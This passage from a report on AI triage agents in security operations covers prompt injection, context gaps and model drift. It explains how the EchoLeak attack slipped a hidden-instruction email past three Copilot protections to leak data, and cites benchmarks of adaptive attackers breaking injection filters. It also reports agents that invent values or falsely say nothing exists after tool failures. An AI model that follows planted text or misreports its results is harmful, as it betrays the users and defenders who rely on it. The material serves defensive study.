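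They also reveal a gap in the automatic checks used against hallucination. A program that only confirms that the address in a summary appears somewhere in the cited record would have accepted the false address here, because the planted text mentioned it. The program has to compare the summary with the field where the system itself recorded the source.

### EchoLeak: a flaw in a product in use

Prompt injection has worked against a commercial product with several layers of protection, as well as in tests on artificial logs. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's emails and files, by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and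 leak confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past each of Copilot's three relevant protections. A filter that looked for injected instructions missed the email. A second filter, which removed outside links from Copilot's answers, missed one type of link. A third protection let the user's screen load content only from approved addresses, but the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list. None of these failures would have been enough alone. Several imperfect defences can protect less than they seem to when an attacker has time to study each one.

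Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in that the product was widely used, but researchers carried out the exploit and nobody is known to have lost data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

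The same paper describes a related flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail account. OpenAI's servers sent out the stolen data, so the theft might have left no trace in the telemetry of the user's company. A SOC that uses a vendor-hosted agent could miss a theft for the same reason.

Neither product was a security agent, but security agents also read text from outsiders and have access to confidential records, and many can send information out, even if only by looking up an address on an outside website.

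### How current models perform

Leading models now resist known attacks much better than gpt-4o-mini did. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, including a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks that had worked on a range of models, spread over 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

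The figures for OpenAI's newest models are second-hand. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, puts GPT-6 Astra's failure rate at 8.5% for instructions hidden in documents and other outside content. It gives 4.8% for Opus 5, which matches Anthropic's figure, so both of the article's figures probably come from the Gray Swan benchmark. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's own result for another model, GPT-6 Sol, which amounts to a failure rate of about 3%. The two OpenAI models may have been tested differently, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking them. For Google's newest generation, the only evidence is a statement from a vendor, PromptArmor. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on a Gemini 4 model and says no other known benchmark has managed any.

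Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every try had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. An attacker who can write to a log for free can still make many tries, although each one raises the chance that somebody notices.

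Fixed attacks are also a poor test of defenses against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic therefore reports results for an automated attacker, built by Gray Swan, that learned from practice on 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each. The table gives results for the stronger of two versions of the attacker, with the models' extended reasoning on. The filter inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

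| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 34% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic describes this as a stress test that is harsher than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. That caveat is reasonable, since an intruder usually can't see a SOC agent's reasoning or verdicts and so has little feedback to learn from. But the last column is still hard to dismiss, because a patient attacker got through at least once in nearly every scenario, even though the filter sharply cut the share of successful attempts for three of the four models.

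Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 for cyber-related content, which matters for security teams because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request the screen blocks. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which implies that it fell for nearly nine in ten of the requests it answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and fell for none of them. Part of that gap may be because Gray Swan trains its attackers against earlier Claude models.

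A security agent constantly processes records of attacks, so the same screen might well send much of its work to the older model. Anthropic's tests did not cover security operations, so the share in a SOC could be higher or lower than 64%. An organisation can find out by logging which model answered each request. Until it does, the robustness figure for the model named in the contract may not apply to the model reading its alerts.

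A perfect score needs the same caution. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Both results can be true because the first covers only the attacks the firm tried.

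The larger problem for a SOC is how these benchmarks define a successful attack. The Gray Swan benchmark counts harmful actions such as leaking data, destroying it or moving money. A triage agent that closes an alert because of a planted note does none of these things, since closing alerts is an ordinary part of its job. A low score on these tests is therefore good evidence that injected text won't hijack an agent's actions, but weak evidence that it won't make the agent dismiss a real attack or alter a summary.

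### What each defence leaves open

The simplest defence is to mark data as untrusted. The software wraps each log field in tags, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat anything inside them as evidence, never as a command. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, this cut the success rate of false authority on labels from 68% to 15%. It did much less for summaries, where imitated structure still succeeded 75% of the time. The model has to interpret the tags as text, like the rest of its input. Training models to follow such markers, as Russinovich and colleagues suggest, makes them less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't rule it out.

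Filters look for planted instructions before the model reads them. Simple ones search for known phrases, and more advanced ones use a second model as a classifier. Both can miss unfamiliar phrasing, as Copilot's filter did. In a SOC, deleting what the filter catches also destroys evidence. An instruction to an AI analyst has little legitimate reason to appear in a log, so it is itself a strong sign of an attack. When Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder, the success rate of blunt orders against summaries rose from 5% to 15%. Perhaps the filter removed words that had made the model less likely to follow the orders. It makes more sense to escalate the alert when the filter fires and keep the original text for the analyst. An attacker can then waste analysts' time by setting off the filter on purpose, but that does less harm than a missed intrusion.

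Fixed output forms restrict the model to set options, such as three labels or a few sentences prepared in advance. This prevents some attacks completely. Without free text, for example, the model can't pass on an attacker's contact address, as the models in *The blind sentinel* did. But it can still choose the wrong option, and imitated structure still corrupted 38% of summaries under this defence. On labels, false authority succeeded more often against marking and fixed forms together (33%) than against marking alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suspect that a narrow choice gives a forged claim more influence over the result. Analysts also lose the detail that makes a summary useful.

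An agent can separate reading from acting by using two models. The first reads the untrusted text and has no tools, while the second controls the tools and never sees the raw text. *The blind sentinel* cites this arrangement from guidance by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security standards. The separation stops instructions in a log entry from directly reaching the model that can block an address or send a file. But the second model still depends on what the first reports. If planted text causes the first model to report a theft as a backup, the second will close the alert. The staged agent that Eilertsen and colleagues built has this weakness, because the call that makes the decision reads only a summary.

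The separation works better when the reading model is allowed to return only specific facts, such as an address, a time or a count, and ordinary software checks each one against the original field. But some judgments can't be reduced to such facts. To decide whether an email is attempted fraud, a model has to read it for its meaning. Restricting the agent's actions limits the damage if an injection succeeds, but a triage agent that isn't allowed to dismiss anything saves its team very little work.

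Dismissing an alert therefore requires stronger evidence than escalating it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific fields for any benign verdict and advise taking no action only when software can check the supporting evidence. A SOC could go further and let text that an outsider could have written count towards escalating an alert but never towards closing it. Under that rule, a claim in a web request that the activity is authorised could not help close an alert, but an entry in the company's own register of approved changes could.

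Someone has to identify which fields outsiders can write to, and the answer can change during an attack. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can create files, name machines and perhaps edit the register, so text from inside the company may be planted too. The agent then needs evidence from a system that the compromised account can't change, and some organisations have no such system.

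## Context blindness: missing records and missing local knowledge

An agent that lacks just one fact can close the case on a real attack, even when there is no prompt injection and every sentence in its case note is true.

The missing fact may be a record or a piece of local knowledge. An agent misses a record when it searches the wrong place or time, or when the system that should have logged the activity had stopped logging. Local knowledge is what people in the organisation know about its normal business, such as which server runs the backups or whose contract ended last week. Missing records call for better searches and reliable logging, whereas someone has to write local knowledge down before an agent can find it.

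In the case of the nightly backups, which the SOC manager described to Thurner and colleagues, the language model read the logs correctly but lacked a piece of local knowledge, the backup schedule. A red-team specialist, who attacks organisations to test their defences, told the same researchers that local knowledge is crucial for distinguishing real alarms from false ones, and that a model on its own "does not know the corporate environment".

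The backup case produced only false alarms, but the same missing context can also hide an attack. If an agent has no information that a contractor's contract has ended, a login with that contractor's password looks routine.

Missing records are probably the more dangerous gap, because agents tend to treat finding nothing as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Judging from an overview

Eilertsen and colleagues measured how much difference the records make. They took two half-hour samples of logs from the same web server, one from when an intruder was scanning it and guessing passwords and one from when no attack was under way. In both cases the alert read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small models judged each case 100 times from the alert and an overview of the network sensor's logs (event counts, the most common warnings and the busiest addresses). The same models then judged the cases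 as part of the team's staged agent, which runs searches before it decides.

| Case and evidence | Malicious | Uncertain | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, overview only | 0 | 264 | 136 |
| Attack, with searches | 370 | 23 | 7 |
| No attack, overview only | 0 | 223 | 177 |
| No attack, with searches | 2 | 172 | 226 |

From the overview alone, no model classified the attack as malicious. An "uncertain" verdict would normally send the alert to a person, so the more serious errors were the 136 "benign" verdicts. Of these, 100 came from one model, Gemma 3 27B, which labeled everything benign. With searches, the share of attack runs that ended in dismissal fell from 34% to under 2%. One case summary rests on 286 failed logins to a single account, which the overview couldn't have shown because they were in the server's own login records and not in the network sensor's logs.

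The experiment covers one attack and one invented alert. Repeating it 400 times shows how consistently the models behave on that case, but not how they would handle another. The searches also didn't help every model with harmless activity. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs without an attack, so it would not have saved the analysts any work in those cases.

### Searches that fail silently

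Even when an agent does search, it may find no record of an event that happened. The log may have a gap, or the query may have used a term the system doesn't recognise. The agent may then receive the same empty list as it would if the event had never happened.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied this problem in commercial data services, not security tools. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. In 41% of cases where models met such failures in ordinary tasks, they wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. They tried another term in only 11 of 94 cases, and none of those attempts recovered the data.

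When the researchers put the accepted terms into the tool's machine-readable description, failures on the worst field fell from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used for the tests, though the result does little to promote it. Security logs also have many fields that accept only certain values. One product may record a failed login as a word and another as a number, and an agent that guesses wrong will find no failed logins.

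Software can also alert the agent when a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents told of a failure reported it honestly. Overall, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The software should also alert the agent when it has cut results short. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the whole set.

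An error message can't solve every case, though. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect that it has missed something. If the agent looks for the intruder on the wrong server, the search runs without error and returns nothing. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the query without its filter. If the server has no entries at all for that night, the empty result is no evidence either way.

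### ALERT-BENCH: five agents and 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, the largest test of how agents look for records, from the replayed telemetry described earlier. Unlike in SIABench, the agent starts with only the alert and has to decide what to search for. The telemetry comes from a public dataset that labels which events belonged to an attack, but the agent never sees the labels.

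The team set up GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five different designs. Each design investigated all 1,247 alerts once. Of these alerts, 225 were part of attacks and 1,022 were harmless. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Design | How it works | Attacks dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
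| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks itself checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

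Even the best design dismissed two in five attacks, and extra computation didn't help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attacks. Most of the attacks were detectable with the tools provided, since 199 of the 225 were caught by at least one design. The agents missed attacks mainly because of how they searched and interpreted the results.

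ReAct and Direct-Prompt missed attacks far more often when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, it made almost no difference whether any records came back.

This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise. But comparing two designs suggests that the empty results themselves caused some of the missed attacks. When records came back, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated nearly the same share of attacks (72.4% and 69.7%). ReAct could run more searches, yet it ended with no records more often, in about 70 attack cases against about 55 for Direct-Prompt. Its later searches also seem to have made it less likely to escalate. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of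 its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two had.

Missing records explain only part of the failure. The five designs together made 602 wrong dismissals, and in 391 of these the agent had found at least one record. It may have found the wrong records or misread the right ones.

Four of the five agent designs also averaged fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert, the riskier decision, than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating.

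### What an empty search is worth

The published counts show how little an agent learns when it finds nothing. Across the five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after searches that returned no records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211 were attacks, so the dismissals were right 81.6% of the time. Closing alerts at random would have been right about as often, because 82.0% of all the alerts were harmless.

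Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. In its simplest form it uses odds, here the number of harmless alerts for each attack:

odds after = odds before × (share of harmless alerts with this outcome ÷ share of attacks with this outcome)

The outcome measured here is an investigation that finds no records and ends with the alert being dismissed. Five designs each investigated every alert, for a total of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts and 1,125 of attacks.

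- Odds before: 1,022 ÷ 225 = 4.54
- Share of harmless alerts with this outcome: 937 ÷ 5,110 = 18.3%
- Share of attacks with this outcome: 211 ÷ 1,125 = 18.8%
- Odds after: 4.54 × (18.3 ÷ 18.8) = about 4.44, or 81.6% harmless

The ratio in brackets is 0.98. A ratio of 1 would mean the outcome carried no information, so the agents learned almost nothing from finding no records. Dismissals made after at least one record came back were better founded. Their ratio, calculated the same way, is about 2.3, and they were right 91% of the time.

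In a queue with only 2% attacks, the same ratio would make about 98% of dismissals correct, which would hide the weakness.

An empty search can be strong evidence against an attack, but only if the search would probably have found something had there been one. For the 02:10 transfer, suppose that a login from an unfamiliar address precedes 90% of thefts and 10% of harmless transfers (these numbers are invented). The agent searches for such a login and finds none. That happens with 90% of harmless transfers and 10% of thefts, so the ratio is 9, and the chance that the transfer is harmless rises from 82% to almost 98%. But if that night's login records were missing, the search would find nothing in either case, so the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 82%.

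Before an agent treats an empty result as reassuring, it therefore needs to check whether an attack would have left a trace in the place it searched. None of the five designs included this check.

### Asking the agent to check its own work

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both review a verdict before making it final, and in both the review did more harm than good.

| Design | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken |
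|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 | 25 | 132 |

The reviews changed the agents' verdicts in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and the number of harmless alerts escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed verdicts in both directions about equally often, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67.

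A likely reason is that the reviews brought in little new evidence. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any more records. It reinterpreted the same ones, with its earlier reasoning still in view. If an agent missed the relevant record the first time, more reasoning about the records it already has doesn't help.

### AIDA: stronger evidence before dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a new agent, AIDA. It divides the work between a program that runs the searches and three roles, each a separate call to the language model.

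1. **Search.** A model in the role of Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and adds the results to a permanent record of the case. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
2. **Commit.** The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites the entries that support it.
3. **Challenge.** A second call, the Adversary, receives the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contradictory evidence and gaps.
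4. **Decide.** A third call, the Judge, weighs the verdict against the challenge. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs a positive reason to think the activity harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. If something important is missing, it can order another round, up to three in all.

In one case, the alert was for a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one address in three minutes, concluded that a script must be responsible and proposed escalation with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that no login had failed or come from outside the network, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

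On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of the alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. An agent that made no mistakes would have escalated 18.0%, so the higher rate does not indicate excessive caution. AIDA sent the analysts 218 attacks and only 12 harmless alerts. It ran about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one (4.79 against 2.27), and it retrieved records before every verdict on an attack. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

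The debate between the roles is less clearly responsible for the results. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate, so the Strategist had already flagged every attack that AIDA caught. The Judge also never ordered a second round. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. It escalated five harmless alerts to the full system's one, but processed less than a fifth as much text.

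The large fall in missed attacks probably comes from the Strategist's instructions and the way it gathers evidence. Its instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other searches when the first ones return little, and not to assume an alert is harmless because supporting events are missing. They include a warning that in cases such as scanning, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The tests that removed roles left these instructions in place, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. A SOC could try similar wording on its existing agent with little effort.

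That advice also suits this benchmark unusually well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning, in which an intruder requests many addresses on a website to see what is there. AIDA missed only three of these. It missed four of the other five, including all three alerts from a scan of network services. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion about other kinds of attack, but they give no reason to expect the overall miss rate of 3.1% to hold for them. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

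AIDA missed only one attack out of 20 in a second scenario, which had 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. The missed alert was part of a long scan, but the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared in the scan only once, so the search returned nothing except the alert itself. The Adversary and the Judge can catch bad reasoning but can't run searches, so they read the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal.

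Both scenarios come from the same family of datasets. Results also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 when it ran AIDA, while Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack in ten.

### Too many records

Searching more widely has its own drawback, because a model can miss the relevant facts in a large volume of text. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that their systems produce millions of log entries a day, far more than anyone could give a language model.

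Dropzone AI's *When AI Gets It Wrong* describes a failure caused by missing context in the company's own product. The agent was meant to retrieve traffic between two addresses, but a bug put OR in the query instead of AND, so the search returned all traffic to or from either address. The result was too large for the model to read at once, so the software split it into pieces, and only the first included the original query. Without the query, the model couldn't identify the unrelated traffic in the later pieces, and it reported suspicious connections that didn't exist.

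The company now attaches the query to every piece. It also says that supplying complete information removes up to 99% of apparent hallucinations, but it publishes no data to support this. The bug itself is believable, and Dropzone had no commercial reason to invent it. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in the people-search service, which ignored a badly formatted filter on company size and returned 160,884 records without reporting an error. A careful reader might be suspicious of an empty list, but probably not of a long and plausible one.

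SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Security* lists other effects of too much context, including slower reasoning, loss of focus and false connections between loosely related facts. The article includes no measurements, and it describes too little context as the worse problem.

Designers have to choose between these risks. The staged agent built by Eilertsen and colleagues returns at most five rows per query, which keeps the text short but could easily leave out the row that matters. AIDA gives the Strategist the newest result in full and short summaries of the earlier ones, and keeps the full results in the case record. For many questions, having the database count or group the records first is safer. For example, the answer to "How many other machines contacted this address?" is a single number, and the agent can then open the few records that look unusual.

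### Supplying local knowledge

The agents in ALERT-BENCH had no access to a maintenance calendar or a register of approved changes, so nothing available to them would have solved the nightly-backup problem. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding these sources as tools, but that may be difficult. A security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that many customers own security products that don't work well together, and that the hard part is making the data accessible to a language model at all.

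Written records also go out of date. SecurityWeek notes that a company's inventory of its systems can become inaccurate unless people maintain it. An agent that trusts an outdated entry may do worse than one with no entry, because the entry gives it a documented reason to close an alert.

Another approach is to let an analyst fill the gaps. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an assistant called SOC AI Companion, which they describe in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. It runs on the university's own computers, searches the SIEM and several other tools, and drafts a report that an analyst can question or correct.

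In one case, an alert warned that a web request contained hidden commands meant to attack a website's database. The assistant judged the request malicious based on the alert's name and the sender's poor reputation, and recommended isolating the web server. It had access to the actual traffic but examined it only after the analyst told it to. The request was for an image, and the word "Reverse" in the file name had triggered the rule. The assistant then changed its verdict to a probable false alarm.

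Another ticket depended on knowledge the assistant didn't have. It involved scrambled data that the standard decoding tools couldn't read, so the analyst decoded it by hand, using experience that no one had written down.

The researchers timed themselves on eight real tickets, handling each one both with the assistant and without it. They report an average saving of about 40%, although their published times work out to 36%. The saving depended heavily on which method they used first. The assistant took 56% less time when they had already solved the ticket by hand, but only 4% less when they used it first. First attempts took about 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without, though for different tickets. The test shows that the approach can work, but not how much time it would save other analysts, because it covered only eight tickets and the researchers had built the tool themselves.

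Correcting an agent on one alert doesn't help with the next similar one unless somebody records the lesson. Some of the practitioners that Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that past cases could supply the missing knowledge, but none had a system in use that did this. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, built one for a large company's SOC. For each of four types of alert, a language model wrote a set of rules from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. It then revised the rules repeatedly, and the system accepted only versions that dismissed none of the alerts the analysts had escalated.

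The researchers tested the rules on 150 later alerts of each type. The percentages below are derived from their published scores. "Threats" are alerts that the analysts escalated, so the test measures agreement with the analysts, not with an independent ground truth.

| Alert type | Threats dismissed, without rules | Threats dismissed, with rules | Harmless alerts dismissed, without rules | Harmless alerts dismissed, with rules |
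|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2% | 0% | 11% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 23% | 19% | 68% | 76% |
| Password theft | 17% | 0% | 51% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0% | 0% | 88% | 98% |

For phishing, the local rules let the agent close three times as many harmless alerts without missing a threat. For password theft, the rules also eliminated missed threats but gave analysts slightly more work. For suspicious programs, the agent still dismissed nearly one threat in five.

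Local knowledge can also make an agent worse. Chen and colleagues tried two other methods that learned from the same analyst decisions but aimed only at overall accuracy. On later alerts about suspicious programs, the resulting agents dismissed 51% and 42% of the threats, about twice as many as the agent with no rules. One agent's rulebook was more than five times as long as REFINE's and fitted the old alerts almost perfectly but the new ones badly. Any method that learns from analysts' decisions will also copy their mistakes, such as closing a certain kind of attack as routine.

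REFINE's own rules quickly became less useful for password-theft alerts. The agent agreed with the analysts on 91% of the alerts it had learned from, but on only 54% of later ones. It still caught every threat, but it no longer recognised much of the harmless activity as harmless. Some of the drop is probably overfitting, meaning the rules matched accidental details of the first 100 alerts. The rest may be due to changes in the company's systems and in what its analysts considered normal.

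## Model drift: when a tested agent becomes less accurate

REFINE's rules for password-theft alerts became less accurate in a later period, though nobody had changed the rules or the model that applied them. This can happen when the activity an agent judges changes, even if its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same. An agent can also get worse when the supplier replaces the model, or when the organisation changes the prompts, tools, logs or stored notes the agent relies on.

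### When the world changes

*TESSERACT*, a study of malware detectors by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), distinguishes concept drift, a change in the incoming data, from time decay, the loss of accuracy it causes. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels. In triage, this means a change in how often each combination of evidence and correct answer occurs.

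If x is the evidence in an alert and y is the right answer (attack or harmless), three quantities can change:

- P(x) is how often each kind of activity appears. It changes when a company installs new software that triggers alerts.
- P(y) is the share of alerts that are attacks. It changes when an intruder starts a campaign, or when a new detection rule adds thousands of harmless alerts.
- P(y|x) is the chance that an alert with particular evidence is an attack. It changes when the same activity acquires a new meaning.

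The spread of AI tools inside companies has changed P(x), the distribution of inputs. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a security company's review of 16.9 million alerts from its enterprise customers. Ordinary use of AI tools and agents set off about 73,000 of these alerts, or 0.43%, but the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The company classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off. About 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were real attacks.

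Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords and create network tunnels, as intruders do early in an attack. P(y|x) has probably changed too, because a program reading stored passwords on a developer's computer is now more likely to be a legitimate tool than it was two years ago. A security agent that relies on older cases may escalate too many of these alerts. If someone tells it to ignore coding agents, it may dismiss the few alerts that come from real attacks. The article does not measure how any security agent performed on these alerts. They make up 0.43% of all alerts, so their effect on the total workload is still small.

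Chen and colleagues, who built REFINE, give a simpler example of a change in P(y|x). An alert about contact with a known hostile address may need escalation at first, but analysts can dismiss the same alert once the company's firewall blocks that address.

Their data also suggest a change in P(y). In the earlier period, analysts escalated 9 of 100 alerts about contact with an attacker's server, compared with 5 of 150 later. For password theft, escalations rose from 8 of 100 to 19 of 150. These counts are small, so chance could explain much of the difference.

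### The same agent with fewer attacks

Suppose an agent escalates 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless alerts. The table shows its results on 100,000 alerts before and after attacks become ten times rarer.

| | 1% of alerts are attacks | 0.1% of alerts are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attacks escalated | 950 | 95 |
| Attacks dismissed | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 4,950 | 4,995 |
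| Investigation load | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of escalations that are attacks | 16.1% | 1.9% |

If p is the share of alerts that are attacks, the last row is:

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

The agent still tells attacks from harmless alerts as well as it did before, with a false-negative rate of 5%. But analysts used to find an attack in about one in six escalations (16%), and now they find one in 54. The investigation load hardly changes, so a SOC that tracked only its workload would not notice. To get back to 16%, the agent would have to escalate only about 0.5% of harmless alerts, a tenth of its current rate.

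A rise in attacks has the opposite effect and is more dangerous because the agent seems to improve. If 10% of alerts were attacks, 68% of escalations would be real attacks, but the agent would dismiss 500 attacks instead of 50.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. It also cites measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, about one in 530 of the example agent's escalations would involve a real attack.

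The example also shows that the three quantities are connected. An escalation by this agent is itself evidence, and the chance that it points to an attack fell from 16% to 2% only because P(y) changed. If attacks and harmless alerts each look the same as before, the SOC can correct for the new share of attacks by changing how much evidence the agent needs to escalate. But the agent needs new information if an activity now means something different.

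### Security models tested on later data

Pendlebury and colleagues showed how easily a test can miss drift. Researchers had reported almost perfect scores for programs that detect malicious Android apps, but they often mixed apps from different years and split them at random into training and test sets. A detector could then be trained on one member of a malware family and tested on close variants of it, whereas many of the families it would face in real use are new.

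Researchers tested two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MAMADROID, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of warnings that are correct. When the training and test apps both came from a mix of all three years, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MAMADROID 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

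An unrealistically high share of malware hid the problem again. When malware made up 90% of the apps in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 on the later apps. A program that called every app malware would score about 0.95 on that test, so these results are almost useless for judging detection.

In recent studies, drift often worsened specific kinds of error while leaving average performance nearly unchanged. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of data and tested it on each later month in a 14-month collection. The detector's score for ranking malware above harmless files never fell below 0.9986 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had set its threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files, and the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware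 from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

Detectors lose accuracy at very different speeds. On another malware collection in the same study, detection hardly changed over four months. *DRIFT* (2026) tested programs that recognise the machine-generated web addresses malware uses to contact its operators. Those trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of addresses from later years, and even those trained on 2023 data deteriorated quickly within a year or two.

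These detectors learn statistical patterns from examples, whereas an AI security agent can draw on general knowledge of how attacks work, so it may lose accuracy more slowly. REFINE provides some evidence for this. Without local rules, the same language model agreed with the analysts slightly less often in the later period on two alert types and more often on the other two. With local rules, agreement fell sharply on two types and barely changed on the others. Local knowledge may become outdated faster than general knowledge, though overfitting probably explains part of the fall. The comparison covers one company and two periods, so it can't show how fast agents usually lose accuracy.

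### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change how an agent behaves overnight. In the best-known early evidence, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step.

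*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response to the study's first version, argues that a model can change its behaviour without losing ability. A model acquires its abilities in pretraining, which suppliers don't repeat for an existing model. Later training, which is cheaper and more frequent, affects whether the model uses those abilities. The study's first version had tested only primes, so the critics added 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, without doing the calculation either time.

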